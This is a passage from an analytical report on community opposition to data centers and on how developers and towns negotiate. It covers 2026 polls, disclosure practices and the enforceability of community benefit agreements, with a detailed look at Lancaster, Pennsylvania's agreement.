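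That is true of few pauses, since a company can usually still meet residents while applications are on hold. Adam Waitkunas, a public relations adviser to the industry, told Data Center Frontier that developers can use a moratorium to set up resident committees and show that they are willing to change. He added that developers often return for help only when a moratorium is pending or has already passed. Crosby's point is stronger for long pauses, since residents can't negotiate the details of a project that nobody is allowed to propose.

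Some residents don't accept that better engagement should lead to approval. Kassir (2026) gives the most careful version of that view in *A Question of Fit*, suggesting that a community start with what it already wants to achieve and what it fears losing, then ask whether a data center fits. The community should also compare the project with other realistic uses of the same land, power and water. A town would have good reason to refuse a project that would strain its water supply, even if the developer were completely honest about it.

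Crosby answers that the country can't do without data centers because banks, hospitals and emergency services depend on them. But the country's need for some data centers doesn't mean that any particular town has to accept one.

### Distrust of the process, the building or AI

Polls taken in 2026 show widespread opposition, but the results depend heavily on the wording. In March, Gallup (2026) asked about "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence". The Annenberg Public Policy Center (*Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*, 2026) asked about new data centers in the respondent's area and included "neither support nor oppose" as an answer. The University of Virginia (*Data Center Opinion Project*, 2026) mentioned AI, as Gallup did, but included "no opinion" as an answer.

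| Poll | When in 2026 | Neutral answer offered | Opposed | In favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | March | No | 71% | 27% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February and March | Yes | 49% | 21% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16 to July 19 | Yes | 61% | 14% |
| University of Virginia | June | Yes | 65% | Under 20% |

Gallup and Annenberg surveyed people at about the same time in the spring and got results 22 points apart. The neutral answer probably explains most of the gap. Opposition rose by 12 points when Annenberg repeated its own question, but comparing Gallup's March figure with Annenberg's July figure would suggest that it fell. TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026) reports a similar trend in Heatmap's polling, where strong support fell from 13% to 4% in a year. The November ballot results also suggest that opposition grew.

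Dislike of AI doesn't seem to explain the increase. Annenberg found that 39% of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, statistically unchanged from the spring. People who used AI heavily were more hopeful about it, yet 60% of them opposed a local data center, compared with 64% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month. Opponents in the Virginia survey most often used the words "water", "resources" and "environment". But nearly 80% of respondents said that all five listed factors, including AI development, had influenced them, so many people probably object to both the building and the technology.

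None of these results measures distrust of the approval process. The best evidence on that comes from interviews in the Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground* (2026), a guide for local governments. Several officials and other participants said complaints used to be about specific problems such as noise, air pollution or the distance to homes, but over the previous six to twelve months they had heard more blanket opposition unrelated to any project. One local government interviewee blamed misinformation. Rizer thinks residents no longer trust either government or the technology industry, so new facts from either have little effect.

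A developer can learn more by asking opponents what would change their minds. Some object to the process because they want to know the company's name or need more time to read the noise study, and the developer could fix that within weeks. Others want quieter equipment or a site farther from homes, so the developer may have to redesign or move the facility. Changes to the project won't help with people who object to AI itself.

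### Steps from site search to operation

Kevin Hughes, an executive at the developer STACK Infrastructure, published ten principles for dealing with communities in July 2026. The steps below combine advice from STACK's *Building Trust Before Breaking Ground* with demands from Sanders and other critics.

1. Find out what residents think before signing a letter of intent for the land. Local news, public records and trusted local contacts can reveal an old dispute without revealing the company's interest. If an earlier developer has already angered people on the same site, allow much more time.
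2. Get exclusive rights to the site, then go public. Developers often stay quiet because a rival could bid for the land, and an exclusive option removes most of that risk.
3. Tell elected officials, planning staff and the nearest neighbors at about the same time, under the company's real name. Then meet schools, churches, environmental groups and neighborhood associations. Economic development officials can make introductions, but they mostly speak for people who already want growth.
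4. Publish a short fact sheet well before the first hearing. It should give maximum power and water use, the number of generators, expected noise at the nearest homes, jobs, tax breaks, and the names of the developer, operator and financial backers. Where a figure is uncertain, give a range.
5. Pay for residents' own advisers. Under the NAACP's *Cost Recovery Support Template*, the developer pays a community coalition's lawyers and experts directly, after the coalition approves each invoice. The money can't fund a lawsuit, so residents who want to sue need another source.
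6. Settle who pays for new power and water equipment, and put any benefits in a contract, before the final vote. Kassir warns that a community loses much of its leverage once a project has its approvals and the utility has agreed to serve it.
7. After opening, report power and water use every month and test noise every year, whether or not anyone complains. Use an independent monitor that the developer pays but does not choose.

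STACK also recommends publishing what changed because of residents' comments, such as a larger setback or a better sound barrier. If months of meetings have changed nothing, residents will reasonably conclude that the company had already made its decisions.

AI Now Institute's *Transparency* sets a stricter disclosure standard. It recommends that cities reject any application that can't account for the project's resource use, even if the developer has no tenant yet. That would be hard on companies that build before leasing. They could address most of the concern by committing to limits on power, water and noise that would bind any tenant.

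Confidentiality agreements are one of the most disputed parts of the process. In Virginia, 25 of the 31 localities with existing, approved or proposed data centers had signed one. STACK defends narrow agreements because they let a company share early engineering plans with local staff, but it says elected officials generally shouldn't sign them. Big Rapids Township, Michigan, forbids its officials and employees from signing them on matters of public interest or taxpayer funding. Pima County, Arizona, makes all agreements expire 90 days before a vote. The Pima rule is a sensible compromise because it protects early talks about land prices but gives residents three months to study the project. Developers can also lose support by being secretive. Commissioners in Mooresville, North Carolina, refused to back a $30 billion project without knowing which company was behind it.

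Crosby says developers should pay for the substations and transmission lines their campuses require. Residents should ask for the contract terms behind such a statement. Those terms should show who pays for equipment that serves only the data center, how the utility will divide the cost of upgrades that other customers also use, and who pays if the data center closes early or needs less power than it reserved. A town can write these terms into an agreement with the developer, but state regulators generally decide what an investor-owned utility charges its other customers.

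### What makes a community benefit agreement enforceable

A community benefit agreement is a contract in which a developer promises specified payments, limits or jobs. WilmerHale advises companies to budget for these agreements early because some governments are starting to require them, and a Michigan bill would make one a condition of site plan approval. The Federation of American Scientists compared ten agreements between developers and local governments, most of which had other titles, such as "development agreement".

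The value of an agreement between a developer and a community depends partly on who signs it. Developers often create a limited liability company for a single project, and a contract with a company that has few assets may be worthless. World Resources Institute's *Powering Progress* recommends that the parent company also sign, so that the promises survive if the smaller company goes bankrupt. Either a local government or a coalition of residents can sign for the community. The government has staff and control over permits, but a coalition may better represent the people closest to the site. State law can restrict this choice. Texas, for example, prevents local governments from requiring such agreements.

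Daniel Metzger of Columbia University told Hoplamazian (2026), in *Want an animal shelter?*, that anti-bribery laws make it difficult for a government to accept benefits explicitly in return for approval. Terms addressing a project's own effects, such as water limits or payments for the emergency services it may need, are safer.

Courts can more easily enforce a promise that contains a number. In Frederick County, Maryland, the agreed noise limit is 55 dBA at the property boundary, although the zoning would allow 70. St. Louis negotiated a much weaker clean energy term. The developer must make "reasonable efforts" to reach 50% renewable power and, if it fails, must "endeavor" to buy credits. In Warrenton, Missouri, the developer must create 35 jobs in each of two phases, at an average wage of at least $100,000, or make extra payments in place of taxes, according to a summary by the Federation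 of American Scientists. This contradicts the Federation's own conclusion that none of the ten agreements has binding job requirements.

The remedy should make breaking a promise more expensive than keeping it. St. Louis will compare the data center's actual local taxes with yearly projections, and the developer will owe $15,000 for every $100,000 of shortfall. That covers only 15% of the loss, but the city won't have to prove how the shortfall harmed it. Pima County's agreement is much weaker, because the county gave up the right to ask a court to order the developer to meet its obligations. Under that agreement, disputes about renewable energy go to nonbinding mediation.

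The contract also has to remain binding after a sale. Frederick's terms run with the land, so they bind later owners, and the county must approve any transfer. Middlesex Township's *Community Benefits Agreement* (2026) likewise makes the developer's successors responsible for certain payments if the township lowers its tax rate. In Marysville, Ohio, by contrast, the developer can transfer its agreement to a buyer of its assets without the city's approval and is free of liability once it gives notice.

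Communities should compare the promised payments with the taxes they give up.

| Place | Promised payments | Local tax terms |
|---|---|---|
| Lancaster, Pa. | $20 million | No city tax breaks |
| Cedar Rapids, Iowa | $18 million | 70% rebate for 20 years, worth an estimated $529 million |
| Festus, Mo. | $45 million, including a fire station | No equipment tax for five years, then partial relief |
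| St. Louis, Mo. | Almost $16 million | Developer will seek no tax breaks |
| Frederick County, Md. | More than $110 million | No tax break in the agreement |

Cedar Rapids will give back about $29 in taxes for every dollar the developer pays into the community fund. The deal could still benefit the city if the data center would have gone elsewhere without the rebate, but the $18 million is a poor measure of the deal's value. Frederick County instead agreed to freeze its zoning rules for the project during construction, and a later restriction on the project would count as a breach.

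### Lancaster's agreement, clause by clause

Lancaster reached its agreement in late 2025 with three companies affiliated with the developer Chirisa Technology Parks. The companies plan two data center buildings on an eastern campus and one on a western campus. The city had limited bargaining power. In February 2025, its zoning officer had advised the developers that existing zoning permitted data centers, and they then bought the land.

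Columbia Law School's *Community Benefits Agreements and Data Center Development* (2026) calls the result the first such agreement specifically for data centers, to the law school's knowledge. The clause numbers below are from the November 2025 draft, City of Lancaster's *Community Benefits Agreement* (2025). The main sums match those in the city's summary, *About the Community Benefits Agreement*.

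| Clause | Main term | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 and 5.2, noise | Campus noise at nearby homes may not exceed the quietest hour measured before construction | After the opening test, the city can request only one retest every two years |
| 3.3, energy | All electricity must come from clean sources, or the owner pays a set sum | Credits from anywhere in the country count |
| 3.4, water | At most 20,000 gallons of municipal water a day at each campus | No duty to publish the amount used |
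| 5.1, emergencies | Owners repay the city's response costs above $25,000 | The city bears the first $25,000 |
| 6.2, jobs | Good-faith efforts to hire locally, with percentage goals | No required minimum |
| 8.1 to 8.3, payments | $20 million, backed by a letter of credit or a guarantee | No payment for the western building |
| 9.2 to 9.4, breaches | Time to fix a breach, then court orders; missed payments come from the letter of credit | The city has to pay for any enforcement suit |
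| 9.5 and 13.8, sale | A new owner must take over the obligations | Liability stops at the owner's interest in the property |
| 10.2, start | Most duties begin after final approvals, a construction loan and the start of building | An owner that builds without a loan could dispute its duties |
| 12.2, zoning | New data center rules won't apply to the project | The western campus must file plans within two years |
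| 13.3, outsiders | Only the parties can enforce the agreement | Residents depend on the city |

The $20 million consists of eight payments of $2.5 million, four for each eastern building. Half goes to an economic development fund and half to a city fund for sustainability and clean energy. Columbia puts the total at $20.25 million, but the extra $250,000 is an advance on the first payment. If the companies build only one eastern building, the two funds will receive a total of $10 million. The western building accounts for about half the planned floor area but adds no payments. Spread over all three buildings, the payments come to just under $10 per square foot, compared with $30 in St. Louis.

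A committee of six will decide how to spend the economic development money. The data center owners have two of the seats, and no seat is reserved for a resident.

The water limit is the best clause in the agreement because anyone with access to the meter can check it. The city says a previous user consumed 100,000 to 125,000 gallons a day, so the new limit is a large reduction.

Columbia and the Federation of American Scientists both criticize the noise clause for lacking a decibel number. The criticism is only partly fair, since engineers will set a strict baseline by measuring the quietest hour. If that baseline is 42 decibels at a house at night, the campus could add up to 42 decibels of its own, for a total of about 45. The limited testing is a bigger weakness, because a fan that became noisy just after a retest could bother neighbors for almost two years before the city could request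 another test. The clause also doesn't require a separate test for low-frequency hum.

The clean energy clause is weaker than it sounds. An owner can comply by buying renewable energy credits, certificates that a plant somewhere produced renewable power. An owner that shows it has a ten-year contract for 100% clean energy satisfies the clause for the full 20 years. If the contract covers only 60%, the owner can make a single payment, which is $5 million for an eastern building. If that building used 100 megawatts on average, the other 40% would be about 3.5 million megawatt-hours over ten years, so the payment would come to about $1.43 per megawatt-hour, a small fraction of the price of electricity.

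If all three buildings had 60% contracts, the owners would owe $20 million, but the letter of credit backing this clause is for $10 million. The city's only remedy for a missed payment secured this way is to draw on the letter, so it could end up short unless the owners had to top up the security.

According to a news clipping in *Senate Bill 3 Data Center Regulations* (2026), Lancaster's council later voted to cut the number of potential sites for new data centers from 200 to 16, and residents were still complaining about noise, water and the power grid. The agreement exempts Chirisa's project from the new restrictions. A local group, Lancaster Stands Up, said it received the agreement only two days before the council voted on it. Lancaster therefore did more to meet Sanders's demand for enforceable promises than her demand for early information.

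### Promises that neighbors can take to court

Mims's warning about promises to neighbors seems to conflict with Sanders's demand for enforceable commitments. They agree about what a promise can do, but Mims was advising companies that might be sued, while Sanders is concerned with residents who have no remedy when a company lets them down.

Mims's warning makes most sense for casual promises. A company representative who tells a hearing that neighbors will never hear the data center has made a promise with no decibel limit, end date or cap on damages. But a company that refuses to promise anything confirms the suspicion that Sanders describes, and neighbors can still sue it for nuisance, which doesn't require a promise. Faegre Drinker's more practical approach is to coordinate permitting, public statements and community outreach with legal strategy from the start.

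A written contract can limit the risk in several ways:

- It can give each limit a number, a place and a method of measurement.
- It can separate forecasts, such as expected jobs, from commitments.
- It can give the company notice of a breach and time to fix it.
- It can set fixed payments for particular breaches, with a yearly cap.
- It can name who may enforce it and state that it replaces earlier promises between the parties.

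For example, a developer might agree to a nighttime limit of 50 dBA at the property line. If it exceeded the limit, it would have 30 days to fix the problem, then pay $5,000 for each further night above the limit, up to $500,000 a year. Residents would get a clear remedy, and the company and its lenders would know the most it could owe under that clause.

The hardest choice is who may enforce the contract. Lancaster's ban on outside enforcement protects the owners from thousands of separate claims, but it makes residents rely on the city, which may not want to confront a large taxpayer. A compromise would let one named residents' group enforce the terms if the city declined to, subject to the same caps and notice periods.

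These clauses have limits. A city can't sign away a neighbor's right to sue for nuisance, and a misleading remark stays in the hearing transcript even if a clause in the contract replaces earlier promises.

### What companies pledged and what they delivered

Pledges of money are the easiest to check. According to Hoplamazian, Meta gave bonuses of $50,000 to teachers in Richland Parish, Louisiana, and Compass paid $15 million for an animal shelter in Ellis County, Texas.

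Promises about power costs are much harder to verify. The White House has promoted a Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which is meant to keep data centers from raising other customers' bills. Earthjustice calls such pledges unenforceable and wants state regulators to create special rates for data centers. It argues that even companies that build their own power plants can raise costs for others by increasing demand for fuel. That is plausible, but on a household bill the effect would be hard to separate from those of weather, fuel prices and repairs to old power lines.

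Data centers can also save residents money on electricity, as is happening in Ellendale, North Dakota, because the local utility sells so much power to a new one. The savings depend on the utility's costs and contract, so a developer elsewhere shouldn't promise them without similar terms.

Water pledges have a mixed record. The developer in Imperial County, California, promised to use only recycled wastewater and then sued for river water. In Frederick County, the developer Catellus has agreed to cut its maximum use of drinking water from 1.5 million gallons a day to 300,000. Conduit Street's *Frederick Secures $110M Community Benefits Agreement for Data Center Campus* (2026) notes that the cut takes effect only when a reclaimed water system is running. The county has to build that system with the developer's money, so residents can't yet judge the result.

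Water utilities and environmental advocates told the Federation of American Scientists that they lacked standard reports for individual data centers. Without those reports, they couldn't compare a facility's actual use with what its developer had promised during permitting.

### Whether engagement changes the outcome

Several well-funded attempts to win over residents have failed. In Osage County, Oklahoma, a volunteer fire department turned down $250,000 from Google, more than its annual budget, because of residents' concerns about a planned data center. In Saline, Michigan, OpenAI, Oracle and other companies gave the city $10 million for its recreation center. Mayor Brian Marl told Hoplamazian that the money was not "game-changing" for local opinion and that he was still meeting residents who wanted to stop the project.

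These cases are better evidence about gifts than about engagement. The Saline donation came after neighboring Saline Township had rejected the project, been sued and settled, so it doesn't show what early talks would have achieved. Frederick's agreement also came after the county had approved the development and Maryland's highest court had blocked a referendum on it. *Springdale says benefits discussions with data center developer to begin soon* (Engel, 2026) reports that the borough of Springdale, Pennsylvania, made a benefit agreement one of 19 conditions of approval and then hired a consultant to help negotiate it. The condition gave residents some leverage over the terms, but the borough had already decided to allow the project.

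Ellendale had no formal negotiation. Mayor Don Flaherty admits this may have been naive, but he supports the project and expects the tax base to grow from $3.5 million to $37 million within three years. The town has also had damaged roads, a constant hum and, in some cases, doubled rents. Its experience suggests that a large financial benefit can sometimes win over local leaders without much engagement, though the mayor can't speak for the families who have had to leave.

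STACK says companies that take engagement seriously face less opposition and get through public processes more efficiently, but it gives no figures. A fair test would compare similar projects that began talking to residents at different times. News reports are a poor substitute because projects approved without controversy get little coverage, and developers may try hardest where they already expect trouble.

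Research on wind power gives some support to early engagement. In 2018, Jeremy Firestone and colleagues published a survey of Americans living within five miles of a wind turbine. People who thought the developer had been open and the community could influence the result were more likely to consider the process fair, and those who considered it fair tended to view the turbines more favorably. The survey doesn't prove that openness caused the support, since people who like a project may remember the process more kindly.

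Offering money can backfire. In 1993, the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village, whether they would accept a nuclear waste repository. About 51% said yes, but support fell to about 25% when the researchers added yearly compensation for each resident. A data center is far less frightening than nuclear waste, but when NorthPoint Development proposed paying $10,000 to every household in Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, some residents reacted similarly and called it a bribe.

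The University of Virginia survey suggests that money might still persuade many people. Respondents who did not support a local data center gave a median of $10,000 as the one-time tax rebate that would lead them to say they supported one. Paying that to everyone in a median-sized county would cost about $240 million. Lancaster's $20 million, by comparison, comes to about $345 for each of the city's roughly 58,000 residents. People who answered a hypothetical question may react differently to a real offer, especially if they see it as an attempt to buy their consent.

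In the same survey, 22% of non-supporters said they would accept only a payment of more than $1 million. No developer could afford to pay a whole town that much, so where there are many such residents, a developer has to win approval without their support or look for another site.
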